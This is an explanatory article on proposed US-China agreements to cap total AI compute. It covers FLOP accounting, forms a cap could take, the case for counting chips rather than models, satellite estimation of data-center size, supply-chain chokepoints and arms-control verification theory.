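# Limiting Total AI Compute: Counting Chips and Data Centers in Agreements Against an AI Race

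## What does it mean to limit a country's total AI compute?

A limit on total AI compute is a proposed international agreement in which rival states, in most versions the United States and China, would restrict how much AI computing hardware each holds. AI compute is the computing capacity of specialized processors. Companies need a great deal of it both to build the most capable AI models and to run them for users. No such agreement exists as of December 2026.

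The idea of limiting total compute comes from worry about an arms race. Major powers increasingly treat advanced AI as a national security priority, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists strategic instability and more direct confrontation between them among the possible results. The proposed remedy, arms control, has a long history outside AI. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause in AI development, draws on Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's 1961 definition of arms control as cooperation between potential enemies.

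### Chips, servers and data centers

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, and Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips do the same work. GPUs were first built for computer graphics, and researchers began using them for neural networks around 2010 to 2012, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). GPUs suit neural networks because the computation consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and a GPU can perform thousands of multiplications at once.

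A large model needs many chips, so manufacturers mount several in a server. Nvidia's HGX holds eight H100 chips, the newer GB200 NVL72 links 72 chips in one rack, and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384. Fast network cables join servers into a cluster, which can work on a single job. A data center is the building or campus that houses clusters with their power supply and cooling. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts and take up roughly 2,000 square meters of floor space. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-meter container.

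Companies use these machines for training and inference. In training, the chips repeatedly adjust a model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model performs well on a huge body of data. In inference, the chips run the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Both involve much the same multiplications, so the same hardware can do either. One training run takes vastly more computation than one answer, but popular services give billions of answers. Sastry and colleagues judged in early 2024 that most AI compute was already going to inference.

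Gan treats compute as a budget that a company divides among serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. The model's baseline scenario assumes that a company at full speed puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety research, and 45 percent into serving customers. Real companies also have to divide a limited stock of chips. They can move chips from serving customers to training without buying more, so a stock that looks purely commercial is also a reserve for development. But a limit on the total stock restricts hospital software and office assistants as well as the next frontier model.

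### An amount of computation and a capacity

A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP measure the size of a computation, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measure the capacity of hardware, just as kilometers measure how far a car travels and kilometers per hour measure its speed. Many writers use "FLOPs" for the first and "FLOPS" for the second, which differ only in one capital letter. The forum post *Avoid the abbreviation “FLOPs”* recommends FLOP and FLOP/s instead.

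A project can use a lot of computing hardware while performing few operations. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, cataloged 36 technical advances behind two well-known open models and estimated the operations and hardware used for each where the original papers gave enough detail. The researchers who developed ZeRO, a method for spreading training over many chips, performed a negligible number of operations but used hardware with a capacity of 50,000 trillion FLOP/s, about that of fifty H100s.

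Negotiators would have to agree on one way to count a chip's speed, or two honest declarations of the same hardware could differ by a factor of four. The technical note *peak FLOPS* calculates the top speed of an H100 from its parts: 528 matrix units, each performing 1,024 operations per clock tick, at 1.83 billion ticks a second, give about 989 trillion FLOP/s. That figure is for 16-bit numbers. The chip runs about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, and Nvidia doubles the figure again for calculations in which half the entries are zero, although the chip does no extra arithmetic in that case.

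Real jobs also fall short of the peak, because chips wait for data from memory and from one another. Utilization is the fraction of the peak that a job achieves. Take 10,000 H100s, 16-bit numbers, 50 percent utilization and 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds:

10,000 × (989 × 10¹² FLOP/s) × 0.5 × (8.64 × 10⁶ s) ≈ 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. The cluster in the example reaches that amount in a little over two days. If this were the only limit, the owner would have to stop there but could then start another run of the same size, fitting about forty into the 100 days, or use the whole time for inference. A run limit therefore restricts how much computation goes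 into any one model, but not the number of chips. A stock limit instead restricts how much computation a country can do per month, for all purposes together. If it allowed the country exactly 10,000 H100s, the owner could put all 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP into one model. A country with fewer chips could do the same by running them for longer. A thousand H100s at the same utilization would take a thousand days.

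Several well-known thresholds apply to clusters, which are a larger unit than a single training run but a smaller one than a whole country. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, covered both runs and clusters. According to Sastry and colleagues, it required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and any cluster in a single data center with a capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly 100,000 H100s. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) includes an example with limits of 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for running an AI system. Neither set of thresholds caps a national total, since a country could own fifty clusters that are each just under the threshold.

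Drafters can also use a capacity limit to enforce a run limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP. At that pace, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, which their draft forbids, would take close to two years, so the draft exempts groups of up to 16 H100s from monitoring.

### Stock, flow and what inspectors count

A stock is all the AI compute that a country or company holds on a given date. A flow is the compute that enters or leaves that stock over a period, through production, trade, diversion or retirement. Analysts usually state a stock in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100 chips that would match its peak 8-bit speed. US export rules instead rate each chip by its total processing performance.

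The distinction matters when reading proposals because a pause in AI development can still let the stock of compute grow. In Plan A, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, which Gan summarizes, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, halt frontier development in 2035 and resume in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its compute and inspectors count chips and audit data centers, but companies may keep installing hardware. In Gan's example, compute doubles every six months, so it grows sixteenfold in the first two years. A country that began the pause six months behind and secretly broke it would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier if it started on the first day, but only 5.7 months if it started after two years. The doubling rate is an assumption, but at any rate of growth, the longer chips accumulate, the less time the other side would have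 to respond.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board defines verification as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. A verification object is what inspectors observe or count to judge whether the parties are keeping an agreement. In SALT I, the first US-Soviet agreement on strategic arms, signed in 1972, it was the missile launcher. For a limit on training runs, the object is a computation that runs inside machines for weeks and then ends, while for a limit on total compute, the objects are the chips and the buildings that hold them. The Board lists the total number of AI chips in use, their energy consumption and their computing capability among the things that states could verify.

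Strategic stability is a condition in which no rival gains by striking first or by rushing to build up. Without it, one country may consider sabotage or attack because it expects the other to become unbeatable soon, or each may buy more chips only because it expects the other to do so. Limits on total compute most directly address the buildup, and they reduce the risk of attack only if each government believes the count of the other's compute.

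### Forms a limit can take

Negotiators could write a limit in at least five ways, and the choice determines what each state may build. As a hypothetical example, suppose state A holds 10 million H100e and state B holds 2 million.

| Form | What the parties promise | What A and B may hold after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | Neither holds more than a fixed amount, here 12 million H100e | Up to 12 million each |
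| Ratio | A holds at most five times as much as B | Any amounts within 5 to 1, such as 50 and 10 million |
| Freeze | Neither goes above its holdings on the starting date | 10 and 2 million |
| Cap on growth | Neither adds more than 20 percent a year | About 17.3 and 3.5 million |
| Declared sites | All chips stay in places that the parties have declared | Any amount, in known places |

A ceiling can be set above what countries already have, as in the invented case, or below it. The START I treaty of 1991 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 deployed nuclear warheads each, and Scher and colleagues note that each side had to phase out more than four thousand to comply. In the invented case, an equal ceiling lets B catch up completely, while A can add only a fifth to what it has.

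A ratio fixes how much compute each party may own relative to the other but does not limit the total, so both stocks can grow indefinitely as long as they grow in proportion. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty gave the United States, Britain and Japan battleship tonnages in the ratio 5 to 5 to 3, but it also set a ceiling because it specified fixed tonnages. Under a ratio alone, each party's allowance depends on the other's declaration, so an error in counting one stock changes what both may own. Whether unequal powers would more readily accept a ratio or a ceiling depends on bargaining as much as arithmetic.

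SALT I froze the number of launchers each party had for strategic ballistic missiles. With a freeze, negotiators don't have to argue about numbers, because each side's limit is whatever it has when the freeze begins. This also rewards a party that builds quickly during the talks.

A cap on growth limits how fast a country can add compute. If A and B both grow by the same percentage, the ratio between them stays at 5 to 1, but the gap widens from 8 million H100e to almost 14 million in three years, and B may well object. A treaty could also limit growth by capping chip production. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and verification, and found such caps in two of them.

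The duty to keep all chips in declared sites limits where compute may be but not how much of it exists, so a race could continue under inspection. Its value is in supporting the other four forms, since a ceiling or a ratio means little if a party may lawfully keep chips in places that nobody else knows about. The draft by Scher and colleagues relies on such a duty for every group of chips above 16 H100e.

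### Where matters stand

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but not about limiting hardware. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on what the White House now calls "super intelligence" and to open a channel for serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Neither agreement, as reported, includes a count of chips or a cap on them. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their treaty did not exist. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends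 first steps that would not restrict development now but would let governments restrict it later, such as tracking AI hardware and exchanging the locations of major data centers.

There is no agreement to examine, so the evidence comes from several kinds of document. Draft treaties and scenarios show how the rules might fit together, but not that any government would accept them. Research on verification covers what inspectors could find out. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) made deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions and still concluded that, with a serious effort, states could verify rules for AI in data centers within a few years. Koopmanschap and Barten examine only technical feasibility, not how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. Public estimates indicate how large chip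 stocks are, with wide margins of error. Export controls show how a government defines, licenses and tracks AI chips in practice, but they are restrictions that one state imposes on another, not ones that both accept. Older arms control treaties show rivals accepting counts of their most valued weapons, but those weapons took years to build and changed little between inspections.

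## Why would an agreement against racing count total compute, not individual models?

In an arms race, each government acts on a forecast of what its rival will soon be able to do. A government would have little reason to hurry if it knew that its rival's best AI model would stay slightly behind its own for ten years. It hurries because the rival might have a far better model next year. The case for counting total compute rests on this point and two others: a country's stock of chips largely determines what it could do next, and inspecting its current models would not reveal this.

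### What a rival could do next year

A country with an early lead in AI could use its AI to develop better AI faster and to pull ahead in other technologies, according to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on devices inside chips that would enforce agreed rules. This danger could remain even if an agreement had solved the other problems, including the loss of human control over AI. States would therefore want assurance that AI development will not upset the balance of power.

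The American debate about slowing down follows similar logic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls for a slower pace at the frontier but rejects a full pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, if AI that builds its own successors is as powerful and dangerous as Anthropic believes, the United States can safely slow down only if China does too. In both cases, the worry is much more about what China could do while American labs waited than about what Chinese models do now.

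To overtake a rival, a country needs computing capacity both to train its next model and to run the many smaller experiments that help researchers learn how to train it well. Scher and colleagues write that recent advances in AI have come primarily from putting more compute into training. According to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), a set of estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, OpenAI put about half of its 2025 compute spending into research and development, which corresponds to roughly 900,000 H100 equivalents (H100e).

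A finished model also needs chips to run, and this increasingly matters for AI development. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems doing a growing part of the work of building their successors. Suppose two states have identical models, and each copy needs ten chips to run. The state with 1 million chips can run 100,000 copies at once, while the state with 100,000 chips can run 10,000. An inspector who compared only the models would miss this difference.

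A model is also a poor thing to count because it is a file of numbers that its owner can copy easily, a spy can steal, and a lab can replace within months. A treaty that limits individual models therefore needs extra rules. For example, the draft by Scher and colleagues limits new training runs, but it also bans further training above 10²³ FLOP for models that existed before the agreement. Otherwise, a developer could keep improving an old model instead of starting a new one.

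A single limit on the total stock of chips covers all these uses, because a chip being used for one is unavailable for the others.

Total compute does not fully determine what AI can do. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that each year developers need only about a sixth of the previous year's compute to reach the same capability, so a fixed stock can do more over time. Governments may also want assurance that a rival's AI will not undermine their nuclear deterrent, even if the general balance of power shifts. Counting chips provides little of that assurance, because a small stock might be enough for one specialized military system.

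### The reserve outside the leading labs

A country's leading labs use only some of its chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of the AI compute in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. Other model developers used some of the rest, and much of the rest ran systems other than language models, such as those that choose advertisements and posts for social media users. If someone could redirect all of this compute to the three labs' work, that work would have 3.3 to 5 times as much compute.

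That range depends on who counts as a leading lab and on how many chips were actually running. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab also develop frontier models, but they share chips with the rest of their parent companies. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Epoch AI puts the number in operation at roughly 16 million if installation took one quarter and 12 million if it took two. Adding up the group's median estimates for each lab, and dividing the world total by the sum, gives these multiples:

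| Developers counted | Compute they used, end of 2025 | Multiple if 12 million H100e were running | Multiple if 16 million were running |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | 3.6 million H100e | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| The same three, Google DeepMind and Meta's lab | 6.1 million H100e | 2.0 | 2.6 |

No single state controls the world's compute, so these multiples are upper limits. All five developers are American. To triple the effort of the first three, the United States would need about 10.7 million H100e within its reach, two-thirds of the higher world total. Tripling the effort of all five would take more chips than were running worldwide. The United States does have a reserve, but it is threefold only if the country holds most of the world's chips and DeepMind and Meta's lab count as part of the reserve. The estimate gives no multiple for China because it covers no Chinese developer.

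The reserve outside the leading labs was also shrinking relative to what those labs held. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's compute had grown about fourfold a year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Its illustration supposes that the top two developers together start with 20 percent of world compute and keep growing a third faster than the total. They would hold about 40 percent after two and a half years and 80 percent after five. World compute would fall from 5 times theirs to 2.5 times, and then to 1.25 times. The labs would still have a reserve of their own, since a company such as OpenAI could nearly double its research compute by turning away its customers.

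Redirecting chips would be expensive. Meta's advertising business brings in more than $200 billion a year and depends on the recommendation systems that occupy about half of its AI chips. A government would have to compensate such companies or overrule them, and it might do either only in an emergency. But the change itself can be as simple as signing a contract. In May 2026 SpaceX, which had acquired xAI, agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, with more than 220,000 GPUs (about 280,000 H100e), to Anthropic. The deal moved that capacity from one frontier developer to another without changing the national total.

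A limit on each developer would require tracking its contracts with cloud companies, which own virtually all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Some of those companies also run the two labs' models for their own customers, and Epoch AI calculates that including or excluding this capacity could change a lab's figure by 10 to 25 percent. Estimates for labs inside larger companies are even rougher. Epoch AI's 90 percent range for all the AI compute that Google owned at the end of 2025 is 4.3 to 5.9 million H100 equivalents. For the part that DeepMind used, the range is 1.0 to 2.6 million, so the high end is about two and a half times the low end. Inspectors with access to Google's records could make better estimates than outside analysts, but they would still have to decide which of its projects count as frontier AI.

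Negotiators could instead try to limit only the compute that companies use to make AI more capable. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) argue that a definition of this work should meet several criteria. Restricting the work it covers should slow AI progress substantially, even when companies relabel their work to escape the limit, and experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given activity. Westover and Sheffield acknowledge that treating all work by AI companies as capability work meets all these criteria, but they prefer a narrower definition so that companies can use their remaining compute for safety and outsiders keep access to the models. A limit on total compute is also hard to evade because it makes no exceptions, but it therefore restricts safety research too.

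### Does one large cluster matter more than the total?

Barath Harithas argues in *Securing the AGI Laurel*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that national totals are the wrong thing to watch. He projected that the United States would have about three times as many AI chips as China by the end of 2025. He thought this lead would not decide the contest, because China needs only enough chips in one place for one of its labs to match the best American models. He compares this to nuclear deterrence, which does not require equal arsenals. Leading American training runs used about 100,000 GPUs when he wrote, and he thought China could already match them and might keep up as clusters grew to 300,000 or 500,000.

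A limit on total compute also limits the size of any single cluster, but that limit can be very loose. Harithas projects 4.6 million chips in China, and a cluster of 100,000 would use about 2 percent of them. A treaty could halve that stock and still leave enough for 23 such clusters. Meta's experience also supports him. The largest training run it disclosed in 2025 used 32,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI, although the company had owned more than 700,000 H100e at the end of 2024. To prevent a frontier training run with only a ceiling on total compute, negotiators would have to set the ceiling far below what the major powers hold.

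The weaker part of Harithas's argument is the inference that a country able to match one training run can match its rival. By the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about nine times as much compute for research and development as a cluster of 100,000 H100s supplies. A country that put all its compute into one such cluster might produce a comparable model and then fall behind on experiments for the next one. It would also have fewer chips than its rival to run the model. The nuclear comparison works only if having one such model is enough, just as a small number of surviving warheads may be enough to deter an attack.

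Limiting the size of clusters would not fully replace a limit on total compute either. Harithas reports that China may already be training models across several data centers. As developers get better at this, they could spread a large run over many sites that each comply with the cluster limit, and only a limit on total compute would still constrain them.

Harithas himself expects total compute to matter more later. He writes that if current trends continue, training a single frontier model will take millions of GPUs by 2030, and China will no longer be able to keep up by pooling whatever chips it can find. One training run would then use a large share of a country's chips, so a cap on the country's total would limit individual runs much more tightly. His objection is therefore strongest while the largest runs are small compared with national totals.

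### Limiting capability directly

Governments that fear what AI will be able to do could try to limit its capabilities instead of the hardware. Scher and colleagues would prefer to base their rules on the capabilities of the trained system, although their draft limits training compute. *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026 by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Labs could relax the limits as safety methods and human abilities improve, but before passing each one they would have to show that their safeguards were good enough. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not state where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

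The measure OpenAI suggested is perplexity, which its chief scientist had proposed eight days earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is the inverse of the geometric average of the probabilities the model gives to the fragments of text that actually come next. A model that always gave the right fragment a probability of one-half would have a perplexity of 2, and at one-quarter it would be 4, so lower is better. Researchers often use its logarithm, called the loss. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from prediction and that developers could use this measure to compare their progress.

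One clear advantage of perplexity over a chip count is that it captures progress from better algorithms, which lower a model's perplexity without any new hardware. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, who considers perplexity much better than compute alone for this reason. Two countries with equal stocks of chips could differ greatly in how well they use them.

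Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but described three problems with basing a limit on loss. The most basic is that loss captures only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It does not measure what the model learns afterward through reinforcement learning, when developers reward it for outputs that score well. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have about the same loss, near 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, so a limit on loss would have ranked it as more capable, but it scores 137 to o3's 149.

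The second problem Kaplan raises is that labs can shift the number by changing how they train a model or format the test. The third is that labs barred from improving pretraining will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be the more dangerous path. Labs are also hard to compare because each measures loss on its own private code, so their curves can show who is improving faster but not who is ahead.

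Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much a perplexity limit would slow progress, using reasoning models with published parameters. Among models with the same perplexity, capability still rose 52 percent as fast as it did at the frontier of open-weight reasoning models (95 percent confidence interval: 35 to 75 percent). If the same holds for closed models, a perplexity limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, especially once labs have no other way to improve. A limit on the stock of chips would at least cover reinforcement learning, which needs chips as pretraining does.

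Rival states would face a further difficulty, because evidence of what a model can do is valuable to competitors. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's perplexity scores gives other labs a clearer view of its position. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, explaining that it could speed up other developers. Even with that access, METR and Anthropic's own researchers remained very uncertain how to interpret much of the evidence. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. The United States and China seem unlikely to give each other's inspectors more than Anthropic let an American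 nonprofit publish.

The two companies were also trying to solve a different problem, which was how to keep control of individual AI systems. Kaplan's stated purpose is to avoid AI improving itself without human oversight, and OpenAI would tie the first limit to whether people can still monitor what models do. Even if every lab in two countries obeyed a perfect capability limit, the country with ten times the chips could still run ten times as many copies of its models, and it would be better placed to move ahead whenever the labs raised the limit or one side abandoned it.

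### When each object would be the right one

A capability limit would be the best choice if the main danger were what a single system can do, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developers' control. It would require a test that both sides accepted and neither could game, and enough access to the models to run it. The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that even two companies in the same country do not yet have such a test.

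Limiting the largest cluster makes sense if one training run decides the race and developers must do that run at a single site. One run may be decisive for a while, in the way Harithas describes, but distributed training is making a single site less necessary. A limit on compute for capability research would interfere least with ordinary business, but it would work only if inspectors could tell such research from serving customers or safety work when the same hardware does all three.

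A limit on total compute is the right one only if compute remains a major source of capability, chips move easily from one use to another, and governments fear each other's capacity for growth more than any particular model. The first condition is true today, though better algorithms weaken it every year. The rental of Colossus 1 is good evidence for the second, at least for chips already installed in large data centers. Evidence for the third is thin and comes mostly from company executives and policy analysts. Counting chips would also not reassure a government that considered the permitted ratio intolerable. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, for example, Salib (2026) expects China to reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

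A limit on total compute does not prohibit any particular system, so two states could both stay under their limits and each train a model that neither can control. To prevent that, an agreement would need to limit training runs or capabilities as well as count chips.

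## Why are chips and data centers easier to observe than models or algorithms?

A limit on total compute works only if each government can check the other's chips. Chips are easier for an outsider to check than anything else that goes into an AI model. Sastry and colleagues rated each input to AI development, and the finished model, on four properties: how easily outsiders can detect it, how easily its owner can keep others from using it, how precisely it can be measured, and how few suppliers it has. Computing hardware scored high on all four. Algorithms scored low on detection and exclusion, and trained models scored low on detection and measurement. These ratings are judgments, but they follow from physical differences.

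### What an outsider can see at each stage

An outsider here is an uninvited foreign government or research group. National technical means are a government's own tools for watching another country without its cooperation, such as satellites and signals intelligence. They work well at some stages of AI development and hardly at all at others.

| Stage | Trace visible from outside | Can someone copy it? | Access needed to check it |
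|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factory | A huge plant, years of construction, orders for rare machines | No | Satellite images to find it, production records to know its output |
| AI chip | Almost none by itself, apart from sales and shipping records | No | Those records, or a look at the chip |
| Data center | Large buildings, cooling units, generators, a substation | No | Satellite images for its rough size, entry for an exact count |
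| Training run | Heavy power use, much like that of other work | Yes, by running it again elsewhere | Records from inside the data center |
| Model weights | None | Yes, like any file | The file, and every place a copy might be |
| Algorithm | None, unless its inventors publish it | Yes, even from memory | Source code and the people who wrote it |

A trillion model parameters, or weights, stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Algorithms are even harder to contain. Sastry and colleagues write that the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm.

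Training runs are harder to observe than chips and data centers but easier to observe than models or algorithms. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers a large run fairly visible because it needs chips, power and coordination and can leave evidence before the model is finished. But a data center that serves customers also draws a lot of power. Harack and colleagues note that an observer with good data on how chips are running still has great difficulty telling one kind of work from another, even when nobody is trying to hide anything.

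Any agreement also requires states to show that something does not exist. A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but it has no comparable way to prove that it lacks one. It can show inspectors what one research team does but may be unable to show that there is no second team. Hardware reduces this problem because the supply is finite. If a state has 1 million chips and inspectors can account for 950,000, no more than 50,000 are available for forbidden work. Inspectors who account for 950 copies of a model still cannot put a limit on how many others exist. The chip count fails if the state also makes chips in secret, although Harack and colleagues point out that money and engineers committed to known factories are not available for secret ones.

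### How to size a data center from above

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which the owner has to remove. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the group uses the cooling equipment visible in satellite images to estimate the compute at a site. Its analysts distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or a factory by its combination of cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. They count the cooling units, estimate how much heat each can remove, and use the total to estimate how much power the computers use and then how many chips there are.

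In images of one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and estimated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the site gives a water flow that implies almost exactly the same figure. Some of that capacity cools other equipment, so the computers themselves could draw between about 175 and 210 megawatts. If each chip draws 1 kilowatt and the rest of the server and the network add 74 percent, the overhead that Epoch AI assumes for chips not made by Nvidia, the building would have room for 100,000 to 121,000 chips. At 700 watts per chip, it would hold 144,000 to 173,000. The images alone do not show which chips are inside, so the analysts usually infer the type from what the owner was buying at the time.

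Epoch AI reports that its estimates of computer power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. Larger mistakes happen when analysts misread the equipment. They once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

The method also works in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a data center in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100e and 170 megawatts of computer power, based on satellite images, company statements and the efficiency of Huawei's chips. That is about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, roughly twice what Koopmanschap and Barten estimate for actual H100s. Less efficient chips are easier to notice because they need more power and cooling for the same amount of compute.

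Large sites are also few enough to list. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that about 140 data centers of more than 100 megawatts existed in 2023. The number has grown since, but a government with its own satellites can feasibly check a few hundred industrial sites.

### A supply chain with few suppliers

Satellite images show where chips are likely to be, but the companies that make chips are a better source of evidence on how many exist, because nearly every advanced AI chip depends on the same few companies. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns on silicon. TSMC in Taiwan uses these machines to make most advanced AI chips. In June 2025, the UN Scientific Advisory Board put TSMC's share of the most advanced AI chips at about 90 percent. TSMC also does much of the packaging, which joins a processor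 to its memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron have supplied nearly all of that high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips.

In late 2026 the main exception is China, which is building its own supply chain. Chinese companies have begun to produce HBM, so the three makers are no longer the only ones, but the quantities are still small. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in compute per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two gaps gives Nvidia a lead in total compute of roughly 200 to 1 in 2026 and 100 to 1 in 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* finds a gap of similar scale by a different method, judging that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to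 half of Nvidia's.

Huawei also remains limited to 5 to 7 nanometer-class manufacturing processes, as expected of a company that cannot buy EUV machines. It plans to get around this by stacking circuits vertically, but Epoch AI does not expect the first Ascend chip made this way until 2030. The old description of the supply chain therefore still fits almost all of the world's production, and probably will for a few more years.

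Supply-chain records would help the two sides unequally. Records at TSMC and the big memory makers could help establish how many chips American companies have bought, and how many foreign chips China has bought legally. They would reveal little about the chips China makes for itself, which only Chinese factories could document. Beijing would also notice that every bottleneck in the main supply chain is in the United States or in a place that works closely with it. The UN board observes that verifying compute is contested because chips are easy to withhold and some countries already use export controls to do so. A Chinese negotiator might therefore see a chip registry as little more than a better way to deny China chips.

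### Why a state might refuse to be watched

In 1932 the British Admiralty advised its government against letting foreign inspectors examine British military stores. Stocks of some materials had fallen dangerously low, and the Admiralty thought this was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, use this case and several others to explain why rivals so rarely limit their weapons, even though an arms race leaves both worse off. They argue that monitoring good enough to prove compliance may also show the other side how to win a war or an arms race.

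They express this in a model of two states, one that might secretly arm and one that watches. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, the first state keeps its promise if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret buildup succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the value of the deal, which the cheater loses when the other side finds out. G is the gain from a successful buildup and k is its cost. The left side is the expected loss from cheating and the right side is the expected gain.

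With λ at 0.1, S at 10, G at 50 and k at 1, the deal holds if the chance of detection is at least one-third. If G, the value of success, were 100, the chance would have to be at least eight-ninths. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. They call the maximum the security requirement, because beyond some point the monitoring state learns so much that it would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. If that point came at a detection chance of one-half, only the first deal would be possible. This matters for AI because governments that expect a lead to be decisive will value success very highly.

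Rivals can avoid the problem when they can watch each other from outside. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s needed no inspectors. The great powers discussed limits on aircraft and armies but agreed on none, because a factory for civilian planes could quickly switch to making bombers, and nobody could tell the difference without going inside. The first US-Soviet talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964. SALT I succeeded eight years later, and Coe and Vaynman attribute the different outcome to satellites.

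When outside observation is not enough, an inspection with narrow limits may be. Early in negotiations for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realized that it could not accept them itself. The final treaty used a sensor at a missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type and revealed nothing else about it. Iraq had no such arrangement in the 1990s, and Saddam Hussein's government obstructed inspectors even after it had suspended its weapons programs, because the sites they wanted to see included his palaces and the office that protected him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

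The theory fits these cases well, but some of what it explains depends on what leaders believe. Soviet missiles had not changed when Soviet leaders accepted inspections in the 1980s, but the leaders had decided that their generals' objections reflected bureaucracy and incompetence more than real military secrets. In a later book, Vaynman gives more weight to politics, arguing that uncertainty after a change of leaders or during social unrest can make rivals more willing to reach agreements.

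### Daley's application to AI

Daley applies the argument to a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size. He places AI compute between missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to recognize, and biotechnology, where the same tank can produce beer, vaccines or a weapon. A cluster of AI chips is as visible as a silo, but it may do commercial, scientific and military work in the same week. To check a training run, monitors might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected, how heavily they are used and what they are computing. The answers could also show monitors how fast the country can mobilize its compute, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do military work and how a leading lab organizes its research.

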